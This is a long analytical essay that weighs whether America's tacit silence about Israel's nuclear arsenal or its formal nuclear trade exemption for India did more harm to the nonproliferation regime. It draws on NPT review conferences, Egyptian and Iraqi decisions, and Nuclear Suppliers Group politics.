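American protection explains most of this outcome. Everyone at the conference knew which country the resolution was about, and Moussa's opening speech had mentioned a neighbor with "well known nuclear capabilities." But the silence probably made the wording easier to write. If the United States had officially acknowledged the Israeli arsenal, it would have struggled to defend a text that treated Israel the same as Oman.

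### The conference that never met

Oman, the United Arab Emirates and Djibouti joined the treaty soon afterward, leaving Israel the only Middle Eastern state outside it. Egypt lobbied the 2000 review conference to condemn Israel. After the United States intervened, Israel expected the conference to mention its status but not condemn it, according to JTA's *U.S. Intervention Prevents Isolation of Israel at U.N. Nuclear Conference*.

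Egypt obtained something more specific in 2010, when the review conference asked the UN secretary-general and the three sponsors of the 1995 resolution to convene a conference on the zone in 2012. No review conference since then has agreed on a substantive final document. The states of the region could not agree on an agenda, and the 2012 conference did not take place. On 29 April 2013 the Egyptian delegation walked out of a preparatory meeting in Geneva. *Egypt Protests Inaction on WMD Meeting* (Taylor and Davenport) reports that the delegation's leader, Hisham Badr, demanded an exact date for the conference. *Discussions about consultations for convening a conference* (Fihn, 2013) quotes his complaint that Egypt could not continue to "agree on outcomes that do not get implemented."

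After the postponement, the Finnish diplomat Jaakko Laajava held five rounds of consultations in which Israel and Arab states took part. Israel could therefore discuss a regional ban on nuclear weapons without saying whether it had any. The participants still did not agree on an agenda.

The 2015 review conference broke down over what to do next. Under the final proposal, described in *Mideast Zone Plan Stymies NPT Meeting* (Davenport, 2015), the secretary-general would appoint a special representative by 1 July 2015 and convene a conference by 1 March 2016. If the region's states agreed on an agenda before then, the conference would have to begin within 45 days. The United States objected to the "arbitrary deadline" and to a process that it said did not respect consensus among the participants. Egypt replied that without deadlines Israel would keep refusing to compromise on the agenda.

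Canada and the United Kingdom joined the United States in rejecting the text. Canada argued that the text would impose an outcome on Israel, which had no vote because it was not a party to the treaty. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, thanked the United States for refusing to "single out Israel." Iran, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, accused the United States of wrecking the conference to protect a state that had never signed the treaty.

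The 2015 NPT Review Conference would probably have agreed on a final document without the dispute over the Middle East text. Arguments over disarmament had dominated the four weeks, and the American objection surprised some delegations, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Dominated by Nuclear Disarmament Debates, the NPT Review Conference Fails* (2015). But the Non-Aligned states said they were ready to accept the document despite their dissatisfaction with the disarmament section, and the United States said it could have endorsed everything except the Middle East text. The head of the British delegation blamed the failure on "this issue and this issue alone," as quoted in United Nations University's *Why 2015 NPT Review Conference Fell Apart*.

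The 2015 failure is therefore the clearest damage to the treaty's diplomacy that anyone can trace to Israel's program and American protection of it, but it is much harder to trace to the silence. The two sides disagreed about a deadline and about whether Israel could block the agenda. An American statement that Israel had nuclear weapons would have settled neither question, and might have made Israel less willing to attend.

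Arab states mainly demanded that the norm be applied to Israel and did not dispute its validity. Mubarak went further and talked of leaving the treaty, but he dropped the idea.

### What went wrong in 2026

The 2022 review conference failed because Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, a dispute that had nothing to do with Israel. Israel did figure in the third consecutive failure, on 22 May 2026, though mainly because of its actions against Iran.

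The immediate cause was a single paragraph, the only one still in brackets in the last draft. It expressed serious concern about unresolved violations of safeguards agreements and ended, "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons" (Elbahtimy, 2026, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*). *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the United States insisted on keeping the language about Iran. Iran refused to accept it and also objected that the draft had dropped an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites.

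The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft forward, so no state formally blocked it. The American delegate accused Iran of "holding Treaty members hostage," according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, put more of the responsibility on the United States for insisting on the sentence about Iran and keeping out any condemnation of the attacks.

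Viet might have failed even without that paragraph. South Korea was unhappy that he had dropped a passage on North Korea's weapons from the draft, and the dispute over Zaporizhzhia was still unresolved. The five nuclear-weapon states had also removed most of the specific disarmament commitments. Elbahtimy, who was in New York for the final day, thought many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared whether the draft passed.

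American silence accounts for only a small part of this failure. The arguments were about Iran's compliance and whether states may bomb inspected nuclear facilities. Israel's wish to remain the only nuclear power in the region may help explain why it attacked, but that is a consequence of its own policy and weapons rather than of American silence. The silence also did not stop delegates from raising the subject. Iran's delegate told the closing session that two states with nuclear weapons had attacked his country, and other members argued that the war had made a weapons-free zone more urgent.

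The earlier review conference of 1985 suggests how much consensus depended on the major powers. Israel had destroyed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq in 1981, twelve years after the United States began keeping silent about Israel's arsenal. The conference still reached consensus because the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to get it, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

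Analysts disagree about how much these failures matter. One argument for discounting them is that the treaty's 191 parties remain bound by their obligations even without a final document. Elbahtimy calls this a "self-soothing argument," because a treaty also depends on its members' willingness to keep investing in it. On either view, the dispute over Israel has so far prevented agreement on documents and reduced goodwill, but no Arab state has left the treaty.

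### Saddam Hussein's reasons

Israel's weapons would have done more harm to the norm if they had led other states to build their own. The best evidence that they did comes from Iraqi government records that American forces captured after the 2003 invasion, including recordings and transcripts of Saddam's private meetings.

Speaking to military officials in 1978, Saddam imagined an Arab army massing against Israel, and Israel replying, "We will hit you with the atomic bomb." He said Arab states without a bomb would have to stop, so they should have one. In March 1979 he told senior members of his party that a nuclear weapon would let Iraq fight a long conventional war to recover the land Arab states lost in 1967. Each side's bomb would deter the other's, and Saddam expected larger Arab armies to win the war of attrition that followed. These passages appear in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's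 *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011).

Drawing on the same archive, Brands and Palkki conclude in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011) that Saddam's aims were largely offensive. He wanted to cancel out Israel's nuclear deterrent so that he could start a war. He would not have had that reason if Israel had had no nuclear weapons, but he also wanted to deter Iran and thought that a bomb would support Iraq's claim to lead the Arab world.

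The records are better evidence of how Saddam planned to use a bomb than of why Iraq started its nuclear program. Iraq bought its first reactor in the late 1950s, and the program sped up when Saddam took charge of its atomic energy committee in 1973, five years before the earliest of these statements.

These records show clearly that Saddam treated Israel's arsenal as a fact in 1978, although neither Israel nor the United States had confirmed it. His suspicion was far above the level at which silence stops working in Carnegie and Carson's game, so he would have learned nothing new from official acknowledgement. Acknowledgement might have helped him persuade the Soviet Union to supply the weapon he wanted, but nothing in the records suggests that Soviet doubts about Israel's arsenal were the obstacle.

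No comparable collection of a leader's private conversations has come out of Libya, Syria or Iran. All three governments were hostile to Israel, and its arsenal is a plausible motive for each. But public denunciations of Israel are weak evidence of why a government secretly sought a bomb, since these governments would have made them anyway. Iran also faced a more immediate danger from Iraq, which invaded it in 1980 while pursuing nuclear weapons.

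### Why Egypt gave up the option

Egypt is the most important test, because it was Israel's strongest Arab enemy and later made peace. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Egypt Nuclear Overview* dates the most active phase of Egypt's nuclear program to between 1960 and 1967. That phase began just after Israel announced, in December 1960, that it was building a reactor at Dimona. In 1961 President Gamal Abdel Nasser warned that if Israel acquired nuclear weapons, Egypt would get them "at any costs." Egypt tried to buy a large heavy-water reactor, a type well suited to making plutonium, and reportedly asked the Soviet Union, China and India for weapons or for help in making them.

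This sequence partly supports the officials who later argued for silence, because Egypt reacted to a public disclosure. But the reaction was limited. Nasser never set up a separate budget for nuclear weapons, and scholars still disagree about whether he had decided to build them. After the 1967 war wrecked Egypt's economy, the government froze the program's funding. Elbahtimy (2018), in *Missing the mark*, found that Dimona played only a marginal role in Egypt's decisions leading up to that war.

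Fear of Israel may also explain less of Egypt's nuclear policy than the timing suggests. Walsh (2001), in *Bombs Unbuilt*, tested 15 explanations against 132 nuclear decisions and outcomes, drawing on archives and interviews from Egypt and Australia. Outside threats failed to explain the results, while bureaucratic politics and international institutions explained them much better.

Egypt signed the NPT in 1968 and ratified it in February 1981. By then it had long assumed that Israel had the bomb, and the leak to the *New York Times* had come in 1970. During the peace negotiations of the late 1970s, Egypt asked Israel to join the treaty at the same time, but Israel refused. According to Einhorn, President Anwar Sadat ratified anyway because he cared more about peace, the return of the Sinai and good relations with Washington.

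Egypt officially explained its ratification of the treaty in the United Nations' *Letter dated 26 February 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Egypt* (1981), which does not mention Israel by name. The government wrote that the spread of nuclear weapons threatened everyone's security and that ratification would help to create a nuclear-free zone in the Middle East. It added that Egypt was planning nuclear power plants and now expected help from the industrialized countries. The Nuclear Threat Initiative gives this last reason particular weight, because Egypt had found it very hard to buy reactors while outside the treaty.

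Egypt therefore gave up the option of building nuclear weapons knowing that Israel had probably built them. This is strong evidence against the idea that Israel's bomb was bound to lead other states to build their own, but weaker evidence that silence helped. Sadat might have found ratification harder to defend at home if Israel had openly declared its weapons, but he had already made peace with Israel, which was much more controversial.

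Israel's absence from the NPT did do lasting harm, because Egypt has made its support for new nonproliferation rules conditional on Israel's joining. By 2014 Egypt had refused to sign the Additional Protocol and the treaty banning chemical weapons, and had declined to ratify the treaties banning nuclear tests and biological weapons. The Protocol's wider inspections would be useful in Egypt, because the IAEA found in 2004 that the country had failed to report some of its nuclear experiments and imports. But Egypt objects to Israel's staying outside the NPT, and an American statement about Israel's arsenal would not have resolved that objection.

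### The defence of opacity

Defenders of opacity argue that it let Israel deter its enemies without starting a regional arms race. If Israel had tested or declared its weapons, Arab governments would have faced public pressure to match them. Because it did neither, they could respond through diplomacy. Opacity should also restrain Israeli leaders, who cannot explicitly threaten to use weapons they do not admit to having.

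Arab behavior is consistent with this. In Einhorn's account, Mubarak concluded that the way to end Israel's nuclear monopoly was to get Israel to disarm. Before the 1995 conference, leaders of Gulf and North African states reportedly agreed with the Americans that the main dangers in the region were the Iranian and Iraqi weapons programs. According to *Egypt's Nuclear Dilemma*, from the Israeli security research institute INSS, the consensus in Israel is that Egypt still stands by its 1981 decision.

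But opacity did not keep Israel's nuclear weapons out of Arab politics. Steinberg notes that confronting Israel and the United States over the NPT was very popular in Egypt and strengthened Mubarak's government. Egyptians could hardly have felt so strongly about a bomb they did not believe existed. The peace treaty, American aid and the cost of a weapons program are all simpler explanations than opacity for why that anger did not lead Egyptians to demand their own bomb.

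The argument about threats is more convincing, because Israel lost little by staying vague. Saddam assumed in the 1970s that Israel would use its bomb if Arab armies advanced. In 1991, when Iraq fired about 40 conventional missiles at Israel, he was counting on his chemical weapons to prevent nuclear retaliation. He took the Israeli deterrent seriously without any official statement about it. Israeli leaders could still refer to it indirectly, as Foreign Minister Ehud Barak did in 1996 when he declared that Israel's nuclear policy, "as it is perceived in the eyes of the Arabs," would not change. He was reminding Arab states of the weapons, but much more mildly than a declared nuclear power might have. Opacity has not restrained everyone, as Amichai Eliyahu's remark about bombing Gaza showed.

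### The double standard in the Iran wars

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear program in June 2025, a day after the IAEA's board censured Iran for violating its obligations. The United States then bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Critics in Iran and elsewhere accused Western governments of hypocrisy for policing Iran while tolerating Israel's suspected arsenal, according to The Independent's *As it attacks Iran's nuclear program, Israel maintains ambiguity about its own*. Susi Snyder of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons told the newspaper that Western countries "prefer not to be reminded of their own complicity." Iran repeated the charge at the 2026 review conference, after a second American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February.

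Arab governments have made a different version of this argument. They demand that Israel obey the norm, whereas Iran used Israel's exemption to resist enforcement against itself. Egypt has said since the 1970s that the same rules should apply to every state in the region, and it renewed its call for a weapons-free zone in September 2025, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. Arab states did not all side with Iran, and Gulf governments exchanged sharp replies with its delegation at the 2026 conference.

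The usual answer to the charge is that Iran signed the NPT and Israel did not, the same distinction that Squassoni drew between Iran and India. That explains why inspectors can make demands of Iran, but not why the United States, which wants all countries to forgo nuclear weapons, should protect one program and bomb another. American officials might reply that Israel armed itself before the treaty came into force, or that it has never threatened to destroy another state. Official silence does harm of its own here because it prevents them from giving either reply.

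There is little sign that this weakened support for enforcement. Many governments at the 2026 conference, including Western ones, still wanted to express concern about Iran's violations. The attacks on Iran may do more damage. At a Harvard discussion in April 2026, Matthew Bunn, who studies nuclear security, said the war had greatly increased Iran's incentive to build a weapon, according to Russia Matters' *Belfer Center’s Inaugural Carnesale Convenings Probe the Future of Nuclear Non-Proliferation* (2026). His colleague Graham Allison believed the United States would not have attacked if Iran had already had one. Allison expected more than nine nuclear-armed states within a decade because of the campaign against Iran and growing doubts about whether the United States would defend its allies. Bunn did not expect more than nine, because a usable arsenal is still so expensive and dangerous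 to acquire.

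## What harm did the exemption for India do?

The exemption for India did limited harm to the nonproliferation norm, mostly by weakening discipline among the exporting states. No further country has built nuclear weapons since the deal, and India has not sharply increased the rate at which it builds them, contrary to the critics' two gravest predictions. The deal's defenders were right that inspectors would see more of India's reactors, but some of their larger hopes have not been met.

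### The predictions

Critics feared above all that other countries would decide they could build the bomb and be forgiven later. Paul and Shankar (2007), in *Why the US-India Nuclear Accord is a Good Deal*, quote a New York Times editorial warning that the exemption threatened the mix of rewards and penalties that had kept capable countries, "from South Korea to Turkey to Saudi Arabia," away from nuclear weapons. They also quote Robert Einhorn, a former American negotiator, who said Iranians were already asking why they should give up enrichment when the United States was offering cooperation to India, which had rejected the NPT.

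Einhorn also expected that if the United States ranked nonproliferation below its other foreign policy goals, other suppliers would feel free to do the same. Critics thought China might seek an exception for Pakistan, and Russia one for Iran.

Another prediction was that imported fuel would free India's own scarce uranium for weapons. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2006) argued that this would let India increase its production from 6–10 new bombs a year to several dozen. Six nonproliferation experts and former officials raised the same concern in a February 2006 letter to Congress, according to Dutto (2006). They wanted India to stop producing fissile material for weapons in exchange for the trade.

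Critics also expected states without nuclear weapons to resist new inspection duties, because they had accepted full-scope safeguards and India was about to get the same nuclear trade without them. In *Faulty Promises*, Perkovich (2005) noted that the United States wanted the world to accept India as a responsible possessor of nuclear weapons even though it would not join the NPT. In July 2008, Dhanapala and Kimball (2008) told members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and the IAEA's board that they had a responsibility to block or modify the arrangement. Dhanapala had presided over the 1995 conference that endorsed the full-scope rule.

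The deal's defenders predicted that it would put more of India's reactors under inspection and so limit how many could serve the weapons program. Officials in the Bush administration added that India would tighten its export controls and resist any future temptation to sell sensitive technology. Paul and Shankar argued more broadly that India was a rising power and would grow more defiant if the regime had no place for it. They also thought the deal would not lead other countries to change course, since governments base decisions about building nuclear weapons on domestic and regional concerns.

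The table gives the main figures for testing these claims. The figures for India's arsenal come from the Carnegie Endowment's article and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The figures for the Additional Protocol are rounded.

| | Around the time of the deal | Most recent |
|---|---|---|
| Indian power reactors under safeguards, of the 22 in the separation plan | 6 (2006) | 14 (since 2014) |
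| India's arsenal | Plutonium for 75 to 110 weapons (2006) | About 190 warheads (January 2026) |
| Parties to the NPT | About 190 (2005) | 191 (2026) |
| States with an Additional Protocol in force | About 70 (2005) | About 140 (2023) |

### Did other countries follow India?

SIPRI counted nine nuclear-armed states in January 2026, and all nine had weapons or an advanced weapons program before the deal. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, fifteen months after the Bush–Singh statement, but it had announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003. None of the countries named in the New York Times editorial has built a bomb. Germany, Italy, Japan, Sweden and Switzerland haven't built one either. The treaty headed off weapons programs in those five countries, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty*.

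This is what Paul and Shankar expected, but new nuclear powers are so rare that it is weak proof that the exemption was harmless.

Governments already in trouble over their nuclear programs used the exemption as an argument. In a 2009 essay for the journal *Daedalus*, *Global implications of the U.S.-India deal*, George Perkovich describes a conversation in July 2008 with a North Korean diplomat, who insisted that a nuclear plant promised to his country in 1994 must start operating before North Korea finished disarming. An American objected that this would contradict the basic principles of nonproliferation. "You did it for India," the diplomat replied. When told that North Korea was not India, the diplomat said that the United States had decided India was its friend and treated it accordingly.

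*Nonproliferation Policy Crossroads* (Warburg 2012) reports that Iranian negotiators also cited India when they resisted UN sanctions. But both countries had begun their programs long before 2005. Neither got the treatment India did, and the United States eventually bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

The North Korean diplomat's answer does illustrate a weakness of published exemptions. The United States had given reasons for treating India differently, including its record of not spreading nuclear technology, and those reasons plainly did not apply to North Korea. The diplomat ignored them and attributed the exemption to friendship. He had an obvious interest in doing so, but Perkovich reports that officials and commentators in more than a dozen countries had similarly complained that Washington was changing the rules to suit its own definitions of friends and foes.

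### Imported fuel and India's arsenal

Importing uranium freed India's own supply, which could go to the eight power reactors it had kept outside safeguards. Perkovich writes that the deal left India free to reprocess spent fuel from these reactors for military purposes, although people had previously assumed that the reactors were for electricity.

India was so short of uranium that its power output had fallen, and it quickly arranged imports. In February 2009 it agreed to buy 2,000 tonnes from Russia. It was also reportedly negotiating for 300 tonnes a year from France, and it made a cooperation agreement with Kazakhstan that provided for uranium deliveries.

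But the surge in bomb production did not happen. In 2006 India had enough separated plutonium for 75 to 110 weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment's article, though nobody outside the program knew how many it had built. SIPRI estimates that India had about 190 warheads in January 2026. If India had already turned all its plutonium into weapons in 2006, it has since added four to six a year. If it had used only half, it has added seven or eight a year, which is still within the old range of 6 to 10. At two dozen a year from 2009, it would have added about 400.

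The plutonium figures also suggest that India has not been feeding large amounts of extra plutonium into its weapons program. SIPRI's yearbook puts India's stock of plutonium for weapons at 0.73 tonnes at the start of 2025, give or take 0.17 tonnes. At 4 to 5 kilograms per warhead, the central figure is enough for about 145 to 180 weapons, slightly fewer than the estimated arsenal. This is a loose check, because SIPRI bases its warhead count partly on estimates of fissile material.

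India also holds about 11 tonnes (plus or minus 6) of plutonium separated from the spent fuel of power reactors, roughly fifteen times its weapons stock. SIPRI's yearbook lists this plutonium as not directly available for weapons because India intends it as fuel for breeder reactors. It could still be used in a bomb, even one of a simple design, and India did not place it under safeguards in its 2009 agreement with the IAEA. The critics were therefore right that India could expand its arsenal quickly. Much of that capacity would have existed without the deal, since the reactors and reprocessing plants were already outside inspection, but imported fuel probably made it easier to run those reactors at full power.

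Perkovich's stronger complaint is that the United States did not ask India to stop producing fissile material for weapons. Bush had approved guidance telling his negotiators not to constrain India's strategic capabilities, which practically ruled out that demand. The two governments pointed instead to India's support for a treaty banning such production. Perkovich calls this cynical, because both knew that the treaty would take years and that they disagreed about its terms. A moratorium could have started at once. The United States, Russia, France and Britain had already stopped producing fissile material for weapons, and China probably had too.

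He also argues that the deal gave Indian leaders political cover to build new plants for separating military plutonium, since they could attribute the expense to dividing civilian sites from military ones. According to SIPRI's yearbook, India is still producing military plutonium. India is also enriching uranium to 30–45 percent, which SIPRI's contributors believe is for naval reactors.

India probably would not have accepted a moratorium in exchange for fuel. Perkovich concedes that its decision would depend on China, which neither Washington nor New Delhi tried to bring into talks about limits. According to SIPRI, India has put more of its effort over the past decade into longer-range weapons that seem meant for China. India would have had China as a reason to arm with or without imported uranium.

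Pakistan saw India's fuel imports as a threat and concluded that it needed more fissile material. In 2009 it was building a third plutonium-production reactor at Khushab with Chinese help, and by the start of 2025 it had four in operation. Perkovich points out that Pakistan had planned the third before the deal. The fourth fits the critics' prediction of an arms race better, but Pakistan had been competing with India for decades and was already expanding. Its arsenal had about 170 warheads in January 2026 and had not grown over the previous year.

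### Did non-nuclear states resist new inspections?

For *Are New Nuclear Bargains Attainable?* (2008), Deepti Choubey of the Carnegie Endowment interviewed foreign ministry officials from sixteen states without nuclear weapons, including American allies inside and outside NATO, leading countries of the global south and members of the Non-Aligned Movement. Many American officials hoped that progress on disarmament would persuade such states to accept further nonproliferation duties. The interviewees thought this bargain unfair because the nuclear-weapon states had already promised to disarm, and they wanted those states to keep that promise before asking for anything new.

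Critics of the India deal had predicted the officials' resistance, but the grievance behind it was older. Choubey's key recommendations to the next American administration include ratifying the treaty banning nuclear tests and reconfirming past disarmament commitments, and none of them concerns India. Similarly, the Brazilian diplomat Achilles Zaluar said at the report's launch that the United States had to carry out the 13 disarmament steps agreed in 2000, according to the Carnegie Endowment's summary of the event, *Are New Nuclear Bargains Attainable?* (2008).

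The interviews cannot show much about the exemption's effects. Choubey published her report on 8 October 2008, the day Bush signed the act approving the agreement and about a month after the NSG's decision. Her interviews recorded officials' attitudes while governments were still arguing about the deal, before trade began. The officials also had a reason to sound reluctant, because they wanted something in return for their cooperation.

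There is one reported case of a government acting on its resentment. Perkovich writes that at least one state with ambitions for an advanced nuclear program put off adopting the Additional Protocol because the deal's announcement had dismayed its leaders. His source was one unnamed official he spoke with in May 2009. The story is plausible, but because he does not name the state, nobody can check whether it had other reasons or adopted the Protocol later.

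Any wider effect of the exemption was too small to stop the Additional Protocol from spreading. The number of states with a protocol in force roughly doubled between 2005 and 2023. Most of that growth continued a trend that began when the IAEA approved the model text in 1997, so it does not show that the exemption helped, and growth might have been faster without the deal. Egypt has refused to adopt a protocol because of Israel, but its refusal began before India got its exemption.

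Membership of the treaty has not fallen either, although it was never likely to. It was almost universal before 2005, and a government that resented India's treatment would have lost its own claim to nuclear trade by leaving. A Norwegian diplomat told Perkovich in December 2008 that some countries might use the 2010 review conference to express their displeasure, but the conference reached agreement.

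### The exporters' discipline

The strongest evidence of harm concerns the exporting countries. Perkovich calls the deal "selective non-enforcement" and argues that commerce drove much of it. Germany sells few nuclear goods, but it supported the exemption largely so that India would not shut German firms out of state contracts. Sweden hoped to sell India conventional weapons. Diplomats and members of parliament from smaller NSG countries told Perkovich that they considered the deal very damaging, but that their leaders and companies feared penalties from the United States, France, Russia and India. They said their governments would readily have joined in if an influential country such as Germany had blocked the deal or demanded tougher terms.

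Perkovich was a critic of the deal, and his evidence came from private conversations. But his sources were admitting that their own governments had put trade ahead of a rule they believed in, and such an unflattering admission is more credible. He described the NSG as "the world's only cartel designed to foil profit-taking" that could undermine nuclear security. In 2008 its members learned that the biggest exporters would set the rule aside for a large enough market.

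The exemption also showed that an exception could be made without much consultation. Washington settled the basic terms with India before approaching other suppliers, even France and Russia, which were known to be sympathetic. Perkovich thinks the other suppliers would probably have pushed for stronger conditions if the United States had sought a common approach from the start.

The exemption loosened some national policies. Australia and Japan had refused to sell to India because it rejected full-scope safeguards. Warburg describes both as debating whether to keep that policy. Both later dropped it, Australia with an agreement in 2014 and Japan with one in 2016. Neither country broke a rule, since the NSG already permitted such sales, but both had been stricter than the group and then adopted its new standard.

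China's reactor sales to Pakistan are the main test of whether the damage spread beyond India. Warburg writes that Pakistan asked Washington for a similar exception and then contracted to buy reactors from China. China said the sales came under a 2003 agreement with Pakistan, made before it joined the NSG in 2004, and so fell within the old exception for existing contracts. It did not claim that India's exemption entitled Pakistan to one. The sales are therefore clearer evidence of weak discipline in the NSG than of the Indian precedent's influence, although members that had just approved trade with India were poorly placed to object.

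Apart from the exemption for India, the rule has held up better than critics feared. No other holdout has received an exemption, and Russia did not need one to supply Iran because Iran belongs to the NPT. In 2011 the NSG tightened its rules on enrichment and reprocessing technology, to India's disadvantage.

### Does Saudi Arabia's case owe anything to India's?

In 2025 and 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia were pursuing a nuclear cooperation agreement, and the main dispute was whether it should leave the kingdom free to enrich uranium. The New York Times had listed Saudi Arabia among the countries that the exemption for India might tempt, so the case seems to vindicate the critics, though belatedly.

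Saudi Arabia does not need the exemption that India needed, because it is a non-nuclear-weapon member of the NPT and has to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. American law allows an agreement with a country that enriches uranium, but requires the partner to get American consent before enriching material that the agreement covers. The argument is about how freely Washington should give that consent and whether it should insist on a promise not to enrich at all.

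The most important precedent for that argument is the 2009 agreement between the United States and the United Arab Emirates, in which the UAE gave up enrichment and reprocessing on its own territory. Advocates of strict terms want Saudi Arabia to make the same promise. Iran's enrichment program and Saudi Arabia's own rights under Article IV of the NPT both give the Saudis reasons to refuse that are unrelated to India.

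India's agreement may still have had an indirect influence. The Carnegie Endowment (2007) complained that American negotiators had told Congress they would not share sensitive fuel technology with India and then "caved at the last minute." Anyone bargaining with Washington could conclude that a valued partner can get better terms by holding out. But Congress still prohibited most enrichment and reprocessing exports to India, so a Saudi negotiator who wanted American enrichment technology would find little in the Indian deal to cite. The link would be convincing only if negotiators on either side had relied on the Indian deal, and they had closer precedents.

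### What the defenders got right

The number of Indian power reactors under safeguards rose from six to fourteen, as India had promised in its separation plan. India also brought an Additional Protocol into force in July 2014, though it covers only the civilian program. The exemption gave the IAEA access to eight reactors that it would otherwise have had little prospect of inspecting.

The new inspections did less to limit India's weapons than Paul and Shankar had suggested. They argued that without the deal India could have used all its reactors for weapons. But India had never shown any wish to do that, and it kept every site it considered important to the weapons program closed to inspectors. The inspections mainly ensure that imported fuel stays in civilian use.

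India's export controls have improved on paper, and in 2016 it joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, but here too the deal probably changed less than its supporters claimed. As Paul and Shankar point out, India already had a good record and had turned down approaches from countries such as Libya. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 also obliged it to keep strict controls. When critics asked why the United States should reward India for what it was already obliged to do, officials answered that "Virtue is not its own reward." They argued that India's restraint had been voluntary and that a later government might abandon it. None has, so the deal's value as insurance against that is impossible to measure.

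Supporters also promised a commercial return, and Warburg reports that they valued potential American nuclear sales at up to $150 billion. Tellis had been one of the deal's main champions as a State Department adviser. Fifteen years later, Tellis (2023) thought most private companies would stay wary of the Indian market until India solved its supplier liability problem. He added that both governments had turned from nuclear trade to other parts of their relationship.

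The claim that the deal would bring India, a persistent critic, closer to the regime has come only partly true. India has not tested since 1998, even though Perkovich warned that stocks of imported fuel would help it withstand the penalties for a test. But it has not signed the test ban treaty, and it still rejects the NPT. Paul and Shankar's model for drawing in a dissatisfied power was President Nixon's opening to China in the early 1970s, which took a long time to affect China's nuclear conduct. China joined the NPT only in 1992 and, by their account, kept supplying nuclear materials to Pakistan after that.

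## Which route did more damage?

The evidence does not establish which route did more damage overall. The exemption for India did more harm to the rules on nuclear exports. The silence about Israel seems to have done more harm to treaty diplomacy, but only if the harm from American protection of Israel's program is counted as well.

The table compares the two arrangements. An entry is "documented" if records or public events establish it, "disputed" if the evidence supports more than one reading, and "unknown" if nobody has produced good evidence either way.

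| | Silence about Israel | Exemption for India | Obtained in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the rules | No rule changed (documented) | Congress and the NSG set aside the full-scope safeguards rule for one country (documented) | Israel: no new published promise (documented). India: published commitments, mostly voluntary (documented) |
| Suppliers' conduct | Exporters might have tightened their rules sooner without it (unknown) | Australia and Japan gave up stricter policies of their own (documented) | Israel: any promise about exports (unknown). India: better export controls, some of which it already owed (disputed) |
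| Third states' weapons decisions | Some state may have armed because of the silence itself, as opposed to Israel's weapons (unknown) | Pakistan expanded its production of bomb material, partly under earlier plans (disputed) | Israel: no declared test, which may have eased pressure on Arab governments to arm (disputed). India: a test moratorium that began before the deal (documented) |
| Treaty diplomacy | It may have added to the quarrels over a Middle East zone, including the one that sank the 2015 conference (disputed) | One unnamed state reportedly put off its Additional Protocol (disputed) | Israel: no step toward the treaty (documented). India: inspections at eight more reactors (documented) |
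| Credibility of enforcers | Charges of a double standard may have weakened support for action against Iran (disputed) | North Korean and Iranian officials cited India's treatment in their own defense (documented) | Israel: any gain in credibility (unknown). India: American waivers that lapse if it tests again (documented) |

More harm has been documented from the formal exemption than from tacit tolerance, partly because the exemption left more written records. The evidence about harm is weakest in the row on third states' weapons decisions, which matters most to the nonproliferation norm.

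India publicly committed to more than Israel did, but the deal's supporters overstate how binding those commitments are. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) only took note of India's promises, yet the Heritage Foundation's *Enhancing India's Role in the Global Nonproliferation Regime* claims that the exemption compels India to accept the standards expected of the treaty's nuclear-armed members.

### The case against the exemption

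George Perkovich argued in *Global implications of the U.S.-India deal* that the deal's importance had less to do with India than with the governments that make and enforce the rules. When one government keeps quiet about a friend's weapons, the others can go on applying the rule. But in 2008 all 45 members of the NSG accepted the exception, including some that thought it harmful, so none could later condemn it without condemning its own decision. Three countries that hoped to sell to India (the United States, France and Russia) are also permanent members of the Security Council, which has final responsibility for enforcing the NPT.

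The international institutions did little to slow the deal. The head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, welcomed it on the day Bush and Singh announced it, before anyone had negotiated its terms, and Perkovich thought this undercut efforts to strengthen those terms. The NSG's members obtained only about a dozen changes to the American draft, and a Carnegie Endowment analysis called the changes superficial.

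Perkovich feared that the exception would spread. Governments that had excused India might again put trade ahead of enforcement with Iran, resolve to be firm the next time, and then excuse the next offender because it was also a good customer. An earlier Carnegie Endowment article, from 2006, compared the deal to inflation because the penalties on India had been meant to make nuclear weapons less valuable to own, and removing them raised that value again. In *Why India and Not Israel?* (2008), the historian Avner Cohen wrote that the exemption broke a taboo and contradicted the assumption that the whole nuclear order rested on the NPT.

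The best reply is that no other holdout has received an exemption in the eighteen years since. In 2011 the exporters also tightened their rules on sensitive technology in a way that excluded India. Their support for the exemption was also weaker than the decision implied. At a Carnegie Endowment workshop for NSG members in Brussels in May 2011, participants still disagreed about whether exempting India had been right, which suggests that members still cared about the full-scope rule.

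### The case against the silence

India's exemption is a dated, written decision that names India, so governments that disliked it could object, lose and move on. A Norwegian diplomat told Perkovich that some states might complain at the 2010 review conference but did not want "to undo or revisit the India agreement." The silence about Israel has no such end point, because nobody has said what Israel would have to do, or by when, for the United States to stop protecting it from questions. No one admits to having made a decision about Israel, so Arab governments have nothing to appeal against and have raised the matter at treaty meetings for decades.

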